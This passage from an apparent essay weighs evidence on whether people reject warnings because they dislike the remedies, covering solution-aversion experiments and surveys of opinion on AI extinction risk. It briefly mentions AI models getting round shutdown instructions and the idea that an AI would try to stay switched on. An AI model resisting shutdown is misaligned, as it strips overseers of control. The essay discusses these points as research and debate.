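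This doesn't mean that only four warnings in 88 were false. Hansen and Tickner were studying regulation, so they left out false alarms on which no government acted, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. They also called an alarm false only if they were highly confident that the activity was harmless. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) objects that they labelled risks "real" on weak grounds, such as cautious official assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Hansen and Tickner also began with dangers that critics had already called imaginary, so they had no reason to include tobacco, which by then almost nobody called a false alarm.

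### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose engineers correctly tell ten towns that their dams will burst unless they are repaired. Eight towns repair their dams and two do nothing. A historian who counts only floods will conclude that eight of the ten warnings were false. If drastic repairs work better than cheap ones, the warnings that led to drastic repairs will look false more often.

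A historian who judged warnings only by whether the disaster happened would also mistake the ozone warning for a false alarm. The layer didn't collapse, and a UN panel reported in 2022 that it should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040. To judge the warning, we have to know what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. NASA scientists calculated in 2009 that if the use of CFCs had kept growing, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. They could calculate this because chemists understand how the gases destroy ozone and can measure them in the atmosphere.

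The warning about the millennium bug is harder to judge. People feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and little went wrong. Little also went wrong in some countries that had spent much less, either because the danger was exaggerated or because they were using software that others had already fixed. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency found no false alarm strong enough to include in its first report on early warnings, and considered the bug as a possible one for future study.

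Anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence like NASA's. Ehrlich ruled out this defense in advance when he wrote that the famines would come whatever anyone did.

### Extinction leaves no historians

A warning of human extinction can't appear in a list of warnings that came true, because nobody would be left to write the list. If a thousand planets each had a civilisation with a 50 per cent chance of destroying itself, about five hundred would survive, and the historians on every one of them could truthfully write that no prediction of extinction had ever been right. Survivors would therefore find no extinctions in their record whether the risk had been large or small.

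Some philosophers think that survival can still be evidence that past dangers were small, even though nobody could have observed their own extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he is surely right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, a civilisation that has survived many supposed dangers may have some reason to think that they weren't so dangerous. How far this reasoning applies to extinction is still disputed.

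The problem is also limited, because it applies fully only to disasters that would have left no observers, and most warnings in the historical record concerned smaller ones. Plenty of people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted, so we would know if he had been right. If extinctions usually come after smaller disasters of the same kind, historians can look for those, but they will have less evidence if a superintelligent AI could kill everyone without a smaller disaster first, as Yudkowsky fears.

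### What a fair test would need

A researcher could compare how often drastic and mild warnings proved right. The sample would be every warning of a certain kind that appeared in a few newspapers or scientific journals during a fixed period, so that nobody could add or drop a case after learning how it turned out. One group would grade how drastic the remedies were that the warners asked for at the time, from a warning label to a worldwide ban. Another group, who hadn't seen those grades, would judge whether each danger was real, with separate categories for dangers that people averted and questions that science hasn't settled.

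The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest to testing this. According to a review in *Resources* of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Because he used an existing list, Mazur hadn't chosen the cases to suit his conclusion, and he could judge them against a generation of later science. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The valid ones had more often come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They had also more often appeared when there were few other health scares in the news. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid.

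The review doesn't list severity of the remedy among the features Mazur compared. Someone could grade the 31 warnings on it, but so few cases would reveal only a large difference. For instance, if 8 of 15 warnings with drastic remedies and 10 of 16 with mild ones had been valid, the gap could easily be due to chance. None of the 31 was about human extinction. Warnings about AI also don't fit Mazur's pattern neatly, because they come from both research laboratories and campaign groups, in years with plenty of other alarming news.

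Even if a larger study found that warnings that demanded drastic action were false more often, the remedy might not be the reason. People ask for drastic measures when they predict enormous disasters, and enormous disasters are rare. A critic who already thinks human extinction is very unlikely has allowed for that rarity, and would count it twice by lowering his estimate again because the remedy was drastic. The source of a warning could also explain the pattern. If campaign groups exaggerate more than scientists and also demand more, false alarms will more often come with drastic demands. But someone who already knows that a warning came from a careful laboratory may learn nothing more about the danger from what the laboratory wants done.

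## Experiments on whether people deny problems whose solutions they dislike

We can't tell from the dates whether new substitutes or new evidence made DuPont more willing to limit CFCs, but psychologists can separate such causes in an experiment. They describe the same danger to all participants, but tell half of them about a remedy they will probably like and the other half about one they will probably hate. If the two groups' views of the danger then differ by more than chance would explain, the remedy must have caused the difference.

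These experiments are a version of the cheap-remedy test that uses real people instead of an imaginary benefactor. Each participant hears about only one remedy, so nobody can adjust their answers to look consistent.

### Warming, dirty air and break-ins

Campbell and Kay (2014) reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Solution Aversion*. They wanted to explain why American Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. Some psychologists had suggested that the two parties differ in how much they fear warming itself. Campbell and Kay thought Republicans might instead be reacting to the remedies people usually propose, such as new taxes and regulations.

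Part of the evidence is that people whose political values conflict with the usual environmental remedies also tend to doubt the science. This correlation shows little by itself, because someone who thinks warming is a myth will naturally object to paying a tax to stop it. The three experiments are more informative.

In the first experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. They then evaluated either a tax on carbon emissions or another form of government regulation, or a free-market approach such as innovative green technology. The researchers also asked them how much they thought temperatures would rise. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions*, only 22 per cent of the Republicans who had read about regulation expected at least as much warming as the statement predicted,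 compared with 55 per cent of those who had read about the free-market approach.

The remedy made no difference to the Democrats. That fits the theory if they disliked neither remedy, but it could also happen if most of them had already made up their minds about warming.

The second experiment replaced global warming with air pollution that harms people's lungs. Campbell and Kay again concluded that people doubted the science partly because the proposed remedy clashed with their values.

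The third experiment looked for the effect among liberals, using violent home break-ins as the problem. Some participants read a proposal to loosen gun-control laws, which would let more householders arm themselves, and others read a proposal to tighten them. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposal was to loosen the laws. This result makes it harder to attribute the effect solely to conservative distrust of science, but one experiment on liberals can't show that the two sides are equally prone to it.

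The difference between 22 and 55 per cent is large, but the experiments were small. Each had between 120 and 188 participants, only some of whom were Republicans. If, for example, thirty Republicans read about each remedy, the *95 per cent confidence interval* for the 33-point difference would run from about 10 to 56 percentage points. This interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

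Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If the true difference were 10 points, a study of this size would usually fail to detect it. The result would be statistically significant only if chance raised the measured difference to about 25 points, and researchers are much more likely to publish significant results. Duke Today reports that the researchers themselves thought larger samples would give a clearer picture.

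### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues had found something similar in a 2007 study, before Campbell and Kay named the effect. They showed people a newspaper article about a scientific report, which found that the Earth was warming, that humans were the cause and that the results could be disastrous. In one version the scientists called for stricter rules against pollution, and in the other for more nuclear power. People who dislike regulation and respect traditional authority were more willing to accept the findings when the article recommended nuclear power. When it recommended rules against pollution, they were more sceptical than similar people who had read no article.

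Kahan's group published a larger experiment in 2015, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants first read about limits on carbon emissions, about *geoengineering* (deliberate intervention in the climate, for example to reflect sunlight back into space) or about an unrelated subject. Then they judged the same study of climate change. People with opposing values disagreed less about whether the study was sound if they had read about geoengineering. Those who read about geoengineering were also slightly more worried about the climate than those who read about the unrelated subject, although some critics of geoengineering fear that talk of a technical fix will make people complacent.

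With 3,000 participants, this study is firmer evidence than the Duke experiments. But Kahan explains the result differently. He thinks people consider what accepting a claim would imply about them and their group. A businessman takes an article about emission limits to imply that environmentalists were right about industry all along, and an article about geoengineering to imply that human ingenuity will be needed again. On this account, he would resist the science even if the limits cost him nothing, because he is defending his side's reputation.

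### When people think a remedy is wrong

Dislike of a remedy can also affect what people believe about the remedy itself. In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto asked people about invented moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, and about real controversies, including capital punishment and the harsh interrogation of suspects. They asked how wrong each act was regardless of its results, and what those results would be. The more wrong people thought an act was, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do.

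This finding might only mean that people condemn an act because they expect it to fail, even though they were told to ignore its results. So Liu and Ditto had people read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay discussed the effects of capital punishment, but readers still changed their beliefs about its costs and benefits to match the essay they read.

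People can therefore avoid an unwelcome conclusion in two ways. They can decide that there is no danger, as some of Campbell and Kay's Republicans may have done, or that the remedy would fail. Someone who thinks it wrong to bomb a data centre may find it easy to believe that bombing wouldn't work either. He then rejects the bridging premise but can still think that AI is dangerous. Solution aversion may therefore influence a critic who accepts the danger but calls every remedy useless as much as one who denies the danger.

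People also seem to take a problem more seriously when they like the proposed solution, which Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) call *solution attraction*. In the four experiments in *Solution spillover*, liberals and conservatives came to disagree about how important an issue was when the researchers paired it with a remedy that only one side liked. They attribute this disagreement partly to solution attraction. In one experiment, the belief that one party can gain only at the other's expense also contributed to it. Calling an issue unimportant is different from denying that it exists, though, since someone can think burglary is common and still consider it less important than unemployment.

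### Larger studies

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) thought that some people reject warnings about the climate because they believe the world is just, and can't accept that innocent children will suffer for what their parents did. In their experiments, people with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical after reading a dire message that offered no solution, and less sceptical after reading a dire message that offered a hopeful solution. People with a weak belief in a just world didn't show this pattern. This influential study is worth repeating with more participants, because psychologists have since repeated many famous experiments that way and often found smaller effects, or none.

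Feinberg and Willer's result resembles solution aversion, since changing what people heard about solutions changed their belief in the problem. But one of their experiments had 97 participants and the other only 45. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, acknowledged that the original studies were too small and that public opinion had since changed. They proposed new studies with 6,860 people in total, but the paper's summary gives no results. The proposal doesn't refute the original finding, but the original researchers' view that it needs reassessment is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

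The largest relevant test is a *megastudy*, an experiment that compares many treatments at once. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replications of three well-known ways of presenting climate change, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that the messages persuade anyone. The main study tested the ten most-cited kinds of message on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several of the attitudes the researchers had said in advance they would measure, by 1 to 4 percentage points. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

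Campbell and Kay both co-authored the megastudy, which suggests that it tested a message based on solution aversion. But its abstract lists neither the ten messages nor the six that worked, so it's unclear from the abstract whether such a message was included or how well it worked. If it was included, it changed attitudes by at most 4 points, and by even less if it was one of the four that didn't work.

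If the theory is right, a message about free-market remedies should persuade Republicans but not Democrats, as it did at Duke. Voelkel and colleagues found that the messages worked about equally well in both parties, which they say conflicts with theories that predict a targeted message will affect one group more than another.

The megastudy's 4 points and the Duke experiment's 33 measure different things, so we can't simply compare them. The Duke figure is the difference in how many people accepted one forecast, and a small change of mind can produce a large difference if many people were already close to accepting it. The aversion could also be strong even if the message was too weak to reveal it. Most Americans have heard for years that politicians want to tax carbon, and a paragraph about green technology is unlikely to make a Republican forget that.

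Studies of two other ways of appealing to conservatives have also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a public record of attempts to repeat psychological research, lists a failed replication in 2026 of a study that presented environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. FORRT's *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives* lists a failed replication in 2024 of a study whose messages compared the environment today with the past. Both studies varied how a message described the problem, not which remedy it proposed, so the failures are not direct evidence against solution aversion. They are still a reason to wait for a large replication before relying on the 33-point figure.

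### What a remedy tells people about the speaker

Even if a large study confirmed the Duke result exactly, it wouldn't show that Republicans reject the forecast because they want to avoid a tax. They might be weighing the evidence without any such motive, and treating the remedy as a clue about whoever made the forecast.

The mayor had good reason to discount the engineer's flood warning once he knew her firm would build the wall, and a reader might likewise discount a warning from a climate scientist who calls for a carbon tax. Suppose the reader starts out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that temperatures will rise by 3.2 degrees. The scientist's prediction might raise his estimate to 73 per cent if he trusts her, but only to 47 per cent if he suspects her of exaggerating.

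If a researcher asks, the reader will say he believes the forecast when it comes from the first scientist but not when it comes from the second. He has updated by Bayes's rule, the rule for how much new evidence should change a probability, without letting his dislike of the tax affect his judgement. He may be quite wrong about how often scientists exaggerate, but that mistake isn't wishful thinking.

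The crime experiment has the same difficulty. A supporter of gun control who reads that break-ins are common, and that the answer is to loosen gun laws, may guess that the gun lobby supplied the figures. She would then have a reason to doubt them unrelated to what she wants to be true.

People sometimes judge a scientist by the remedy he recommends. In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by a fictional scientist, Dr Wilson, about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version he only described the danger, in another he also proposed a law to warn the public about it, and in a third he called for a law imposing a more controversial solution. For flu, the milder law would put up signs about hand-washing, and the stronger one would require everyone to get a flu shot each year.

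Participants then rated Dr Wilson on qualities such as honesty and competence. On a scale from 1 to 8, his credibility was 0.38 points lower when he wanted compulsory flu shots than when he only described the danger. Proposing a controversial remedy raised his credibility by 0.26 points for severe weather, but made no clear difference for marijuana or climate change. The effects depended partly on whether readers thought he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. The scale had a small flaw, since the researchers accidentally printed seven numbers beside its eight buttons.

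Dr Wilson lost no credibility over climate change, but that result is an average for all participants, so it may not count against the innocent explanation of the Duke experiment. Republicans may have trusted him less for wanting regulation while Democrats trusted him more, which would leave the average unchanged. Participants also thought the two climate remedies differed less in how controversial they were than hand-washing signs and compulsory flu shots did. In a 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland (cited in *Preregistration*, 2026), people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to act differently.

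The wording of a question can also create a difference between groups. Participants in the Duke experiment predicted how far temperatures would rise, which depends on what people do in the meantime. A Republican who expects green technology to fail and taxes to succeed should predict less warming after reading about taxes. Probably few Republicans think that, and Democrats, who are more likely to think it, gave the same answers in both groups. An experimenter could avoid the problem by asking how much warming there would be if nobody used the remedy.

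Reasoning backward from the wrongness of a carbon tax can't justify the difference between the groups. A Republican might reason that such severe warming would justify a carbon tax, that a carbon tax is wrong, and that the warming will therefore be milder. But he had presumably heard of carbon taxes before the experiment. If he had a good independent reason to think them wrong, he would still have it after reading about green technology, so his estimate of the warming should be the same in either group.

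### Attempts to isolate the motive

We can partly separate distrust from a motive to deny the problem by comparing people who hear a suspicious warning with people who hear none. As with the flood warning, distrust of the speaker can cancel a warning's effect but shouldn't normally leave people less worried than if they had heard nothing. In Kahan's 2007 study, some people became more sceptical than those who had read nothing, which is harder to explain without a motive. Still, they might have thought that if this was the best the scientists could do, the case must be weak.

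In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler used a cleverer test. Suppose a woman thinks a country's crime rate is as likely to be above 40 as below it. A computer chooses at random between a source that always reports correctly whether the rate is above 40 and one that always reports the opposite. She receives the message "It is above 40", and has to say how likely it is to have come from the accurate source.

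The truthful source would send that message if the rate were above 40, and the lying one if it were below. She thinks these are equally likely, so the message gives her no clue about which source sent it, and she should answer 50 per cent. If she gives a higher figure when the message suits her party and a lower one when it doesn't, her earlier beliefs and her opinion of the source can't explain the difference. Thaler found that people did this on several subjects, including climate change, crime and gun laws.

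Thaler's experiment is good evidence that political motives can distort judgement about facts. But his participants were reacting to welcome and unwelcome facts, and his messages didn't propose any remedies, so the experiment makes solution aversion more believable without testing it.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, looked for a different motive and didn't find it. They thought people who harm the climate might excuse themselves by doubting that humans are responsible for warming. They assigned 4,000 American adults to five groups. In one, participants could take $20 that would otherwise go to a climate charity. In a comparison group, participants could only choose which of two climate charities got the money, so they had nothing to excuse. Both groups then guessed how many climate scientists out of a hundred doubt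 that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and could earn up to $4 for an accurate guess. One participant in ten, chosen at random, received money for one of their decisions.

About 41 per cent of the people who could take the $20 did so. But everyone who had that option, taken together, guessed that 33 scientists in a hundred were doubters, while the comparison group guessed 36. Stoetzer and Zimmermann had predicted a difference in the opposite direction, and this one could easily be due to chance. The upper end of the confidence interval is an increase in doubt of less than one point, so the temptation can't have made people much more sceptical on average.

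Other participants faced the same choices about money and then chose between two videos, one that followed the science and one that played down climate change. About half chose the second video, whether or not they had been able to keep the $20. The last group knew about the videos before deciding about the money, so anyone who wanted an excuse could have planned to take the money and watch the second video. About 44 per cent took the money, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't know about the videos, and this difference could also be due to chance.

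Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest two explanations for these results. Motivated reasoning may matter little in this area, perhaps because most people don't feel guilty enough about harming the climate to need an excuse. Or people may have stronger motives than the one the experiment gave them, such as loyalty to a political group. The second explanation would fit Thaler's results, which came from messages that made a party look good or bad. It would also fit the gap between parties in the comparison group for the videos, where 60 per cent of Republicans and 39 per cent of Democrats chose the slanted video even though they had no money to make excuses for.

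People's beliefs may also have moved in opposite directions, which an average wouldn't show. Someone who gave up $20 for the climate might have become *more* convinced that scientists agree about climate change, to feel the sacrifice was worthwhile. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some signs of this among people who already thought few scientists were doubters, but they hadn't planned that analysis, so the evidence is only suggestive.

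None of the study's participants read about a carbon tax or any other unwelcome remedy, so the study doesn't refute Campbell and Kay. It does count against a broader claim often made when citing solution aversion, that people believe whatever lets them carry on as they are. A driver who doesn't want to give up his car may doubt the science for other reasons, or accept it and keep driving.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann also say that most earlier evidence about political parties and climate beliefs can't distinguish motivated reasoning from other ways of forming beliefs, because researchers can't assign people to parties at random. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument in 2019, pointing out that two people who both want the truth can draw opposite conclusions from the same report if they trust different sources. Experiments like Campbell and Kay's avoid part of this problem by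 assigning the remedy at random, but changing the remedy may also change what readers think of the source.

Another possibility is that people in these experiments don't believe what they say. A Republican who has just read about a carbon tax may reject the forecast to protest the tax. John Bullock and his colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers substantially narrowed the gap between what Democrats and Republicans said about political facts. Stoetzer and Zimmermann paid for accuracy, so probably fewer of their participants answered in protest.

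A better test of solution aversion could combine these precautions. The experimenter would toss a coin in front of the participants to decide which remedy they read about, and tell them that the scientists behind the forecast had recommended neither. She would ask what will happen if nobody acts, and pay for accurate answers to questions that can already be checked, such as how much the Earth has warmed since 1900. A third group would read the forecast without a remedy. If people who dislike taxes still doubted the facts more after reading about a tax, distrust of the speaker or protest couldn't explain it, and motivated reasoning would be the most likely explanation.

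### From a group to one person's belief

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would reveal little about any one participant. If the Duke figures are taken at face value, then out of a hundred Republicans in each group, 78 reject the forecast after reading about regulation and 45 reject it after reading about the free market. If reading about regulation never makes a Republican more willing to accept the forecast, about 45 of the 78 would have rejected it whichever remedy they read about, and the remedy explains the answers of the other 33.

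So if we accuse one of the 78 of denying the forecast because he dislikes regulation, we will be wrong more often than right. Nobody can tell which of them would have answered differently, because each read about only one remedy. Some of the 45 may have come to doubt climate science years earlier because they disliked carbon taxes. The true share who deny the problem because they dislike a remedy could therefore be higher, but the experiment can't show whether it is.

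Conclusions about a particular person need evidence about that person. It would be suspicious if he accepted a computer model's prediction of the cost of a tax but rejected a similar model's prediction of the weather, or if his doubts disappeared when somebody suggested a remedy he liked. He might still have a good explanation, such as that the second model had failed several tests.

The experiments provide even less evidence about whether the forecast is true, because the researchers' choice of which remedy people read about has no bearing on its accuracy. Someone who doubts the forecast only because he hates the tax could still be right by luck, like the finance minister with his guess about the asteroid.

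A comparison between two remedies can't show which group made the mistake. Reading about a tax may have made some Republicans too sceptical, or reading about green technology may have made others too trusting. In the crime experiment, supporters of gun control who read about a remedy they disliked might have judged accurately how common break-ins are, while those who read about one they liked overestimated it. To find out, we would have to compare their answers with crime surveys and police records.

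## What is known about motives in the dispute over AI risk

People who fear AI often suspect that those who doubt the danger can't face what they would have to give up. This is hard to check, since hardly anyone would admit to reasoning that AI must be safe because they couldn't bear a halt to its development. But if this reasoning is common, there should be some trace of it in the reasons doubters give, even if those aren't always their real reasons.

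### What Americans said in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with it and 26 per cent disagreed. Its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, put the statement to a new sample, asked people to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31 per cent who disagreed.

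Of these, 36 per cent said that other problems mattered more, often climate change. About 23 per cent said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it wasn't a threat yet. Smaller groups thought that people would always control AI (9 per cent) or that it wasn't capable of doing such harm (5 per cent). None of the themes concerned what a remedy would require.

The nearest theme is the benefits of AI, which 9 per cent mentioned, or about thirty people. One of them was weighing evidence in the ordinary way, and thought AI was doing more good than harm at the moment but that the answer would probably change if AI became more harmful. Others wanted people to embrace AI or disliked the gloom. Some of these may have been reasoning backward from the conclusion they wanted, but a two-line comment is too short to show it.

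The survey is weak evidence that the inference is rare, because agreeing with the statement didn't require anyone to give anything up. A "global priority" could mean a few more research grants. People might have thought harder about what it would require if the statement had called for closing data centres. Many of those who put other problems first didn't deny the danger. The answers are also old, and one person was reassured because Siri still couldn't take dictation properly.

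### Three popular arguments

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews and reconstructed the three they considered most popular as arguments with numbered premises. None of the three treats the burden of making AI safe as evidence that it is safe.

The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. Like Kaplan's complaint that the warning is counterproductive, it concerns the warning's effects, and it concludes only that the talk distracts people. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it does. They note that investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does.

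The second argument is that AI can destroy us only through human failings such as carelessness and malice. We already have good reason to guard against those, so we needn't devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. This may be too optimistic a view of human failings, but the argument doesn't include the claim that a halt would be intolerable.

The third argument holds that people will have several chances to stop before a dangerous AI exists. Steven Pinker wrote of an imaginary all-powerful doomsday computer: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

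Pinker's reasoning is almost the opposite of the backward inference, in which a person is calm because he thinks refusing to build the machine would be unbearable. Pinker is calm because he thinks refusing would be easy. Nobody can consistently use both arguments, because being able to stop keeps us safe only if we would actually do it.

Swoboda and colleagues chose the arguments by their own judgement, so readers can't learn from their paper how common each one is. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk. This is a reason to check that the paper treats the critics fairly. Readers can do so because it quotes the critics and sets out every premise.

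### Reasons given on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the best source for counts. It covers eight years of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which scientists and technology executives talk for two or three hours at a time. Two language models each listed a guest's conclusions about the risks of AI and the premises behind them, including premises the guest seemed to take for granted. A third model compared the two lists and produced a final version. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

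The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues then had the models group the causal arguments on each side, and matched them by hand to five underlying questions. The table shows how many chains of reasoning fall under each question, though some are probably counted more than once.

| Question | Optimistic chains | Pessimistic chains |
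|---|---|---|
| How quickly could AI become powerful enough to matter? | 21 | 35 |
| Can people control what it wants and does? | 29 | 35 |
| Does the risk come from human misuse? | 12 | 16 |
| Would AI protect humanity or replace it? | 20 | 16 |
| Is it too early for precautions, or too late? | 19 | 13 |

Only five of the 101 optimistic chains include complaints about restrictions. In four, the speakers argue that fear of doom leads to harmful rules and draws attention away from more concrete worries. In the fifth, the speaker compares talk of doom to a religion and says it does harm when it controls regulation. Even these aren't clear cases of the backward inference, because the speakers first call the fears contrived or unfounded and then object to rules based on them.

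Halting AI development appears just as rarely on the pessimistic side, where one chain out of 115 says that survival requires it. Guests may have discussed a halt in passing without basing an argument on it, but a doubter who seldom hears anyone demand a halt has little occasion to reject arguments for AI risk because they would require one.

On this podcast, accusations of wishful thinking are slightly more common than complaints about restrictions. Six speakers each gave a pessimistic chain that blamed complacency and denial, including motivated thinking by researchers who find the risks unsettling. So speakers accused people who doubt AI risk of motivated denial at least as often as those doubters said anything resembling the backward inference. The numbers are tiny, though, and the guests on one podcast aren't typical of people who doubt AI risk.

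The models also compared optimists with pessimists in pairs to find where their arguments first diverged. About 40 per cent of these basic disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and only 11 per cent concerned values. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that defences can keep up, whereas Yampolskiy thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

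A dispute over AI forecasts may really be about policy, because a person who dislikes a policy can express the dislike as a forecast. In a study by Liu and Ditto, people who read an essay that discussed only the morality of capital punishment also changed their minds about what it achieves. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Their method would identify a guest who said that AI can't be dangerous because halting its development would ruin us, but not one who thought this and talked about computing power instead.

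### Testing the inference on AI

An experiment could detect some of the motives that people don't state. Campbell and Kay's method of varying the proposed remedy would work for AI, but copying their experiment without changes could give misleading results.

As with the cheap-remedy test, a remedy that made AI easier to control would give people a good reason to worry less. An extreme proposal may also frighten people, who may assume that nobody would suggest bombing data centres over a small risk. This would raise their estimates of the risk and could hide any solution aversion.

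A better experiment would keep the remedy the same and vary what it costs the participants. Everyone would read the same description of the danger and of a treaty to halt AI. Half would read that the halt would cut their pensions by a fifth, and the other half that a fund had already been set aside to cover all such losses. The researcher would ask both groups how likely a catastrophe is if there is no treaty. A pension cut is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, so a lower estimate from the group facing the loss would be hard to explain without a motive.

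Nobody can yet check a prediction about extinction, but a researcher could pay people for correct guesses about the results of published experiments, such as how often a leading model got round an instruction to shut down. People who hope AI is safe might guess too low.

The study would need around 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, if about half of one group thought a catastrophe likely. The researcher would also want to know in advance how each participant felt about a halt, since someone who would welcome one might not mind what it required of them.

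### Money and careers

People who work in AI have more to lose from a halt than most, so they are an obvious group to suspect. Koçak and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They recorded each guest's profession and compared the conclusions guests drew on every AI topic, from jobs to privacy. Their figures imply that if academics reached optimistic and pessimistic conclusions equally often, industry leaders would reach about 36 pessimistic conclusions for every 100 optimistic ones, and technical staff in industry would reach about 41.

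That is a big gap. It could exist because money affects judgement, because optimists go to work in industry while worriers stay at universities, or because people who build AI know things about it that make them less worried. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same people over several years and see whether their opinions changed after they changed jobs. The comparison also groups all the risks of AI together, although an executive can be optimistic about employment and worried about extinction.

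Ignorance is another possible reason for doubt. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the ideas behind AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea, which Thorstad disputes, that almost any AI would try to stay switched on. Someone who has never heard an argument can't be rejecting it because of what it would require, though they may have avoided it for that reason or may have been busy with their own research.

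Many researchers whose living depends on AI still think it could end in disaster. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences estimated the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put it at 10 per cent or more. Most of the researchers invited didn't reply, and those who worry may have been keener to answer, so the percentages may be too high, but the number who gave such estimates is still large.

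### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes its request that the American government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written the next day, reports 1,224 signatures and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic as companies.

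Many of the AI workers who signed the letter would lose money if AI development slowed down, so their signatures are evidence against the simple view that people believe whatever benefits them financially. But the signatories are asking for much less than a halt. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they want the tools to slow AI down in case this ever becomes necessary. Someone worried only about cyber attacks or unemployment could sign the letter without accepting the danger premise.

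Signing probably didn't take much courage either. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees seldom get into trouble for agreeing with their employer. Still, some signers withheld their names because they felt unsafe or didn't care for publicity. On a copy of the list from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous.

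The signatories acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down alone. A sincere person would say this because a company that stopped by itself would fall behind without making the world much safer, but so would a cynical one, because a rule that binds every competitor hurts a company less than one that binds it alone. Readers therefore can't tell from the letter which motive was stronger, and the more than a thousand signatories surely had many motives.

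### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, went further than signing a statement. He resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also wrote that he was leaving the industry altogether.

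In his announcement, Coxon said that the fear inside AI companies is "not a marketing stunt", and that senior people often choose their words to sound sensible in the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes this alongside the reply from Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment, who agreed with him. If Coxon is right, some insiders have a motive to understate the danger in public, and outsiders who hear only their public remarks will underestimate how worried they are.

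Coxon's finances make it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic. Its staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if governments took his advice. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he thinks slowing the race may require agreements between the companies or a temporary ban on some advances.

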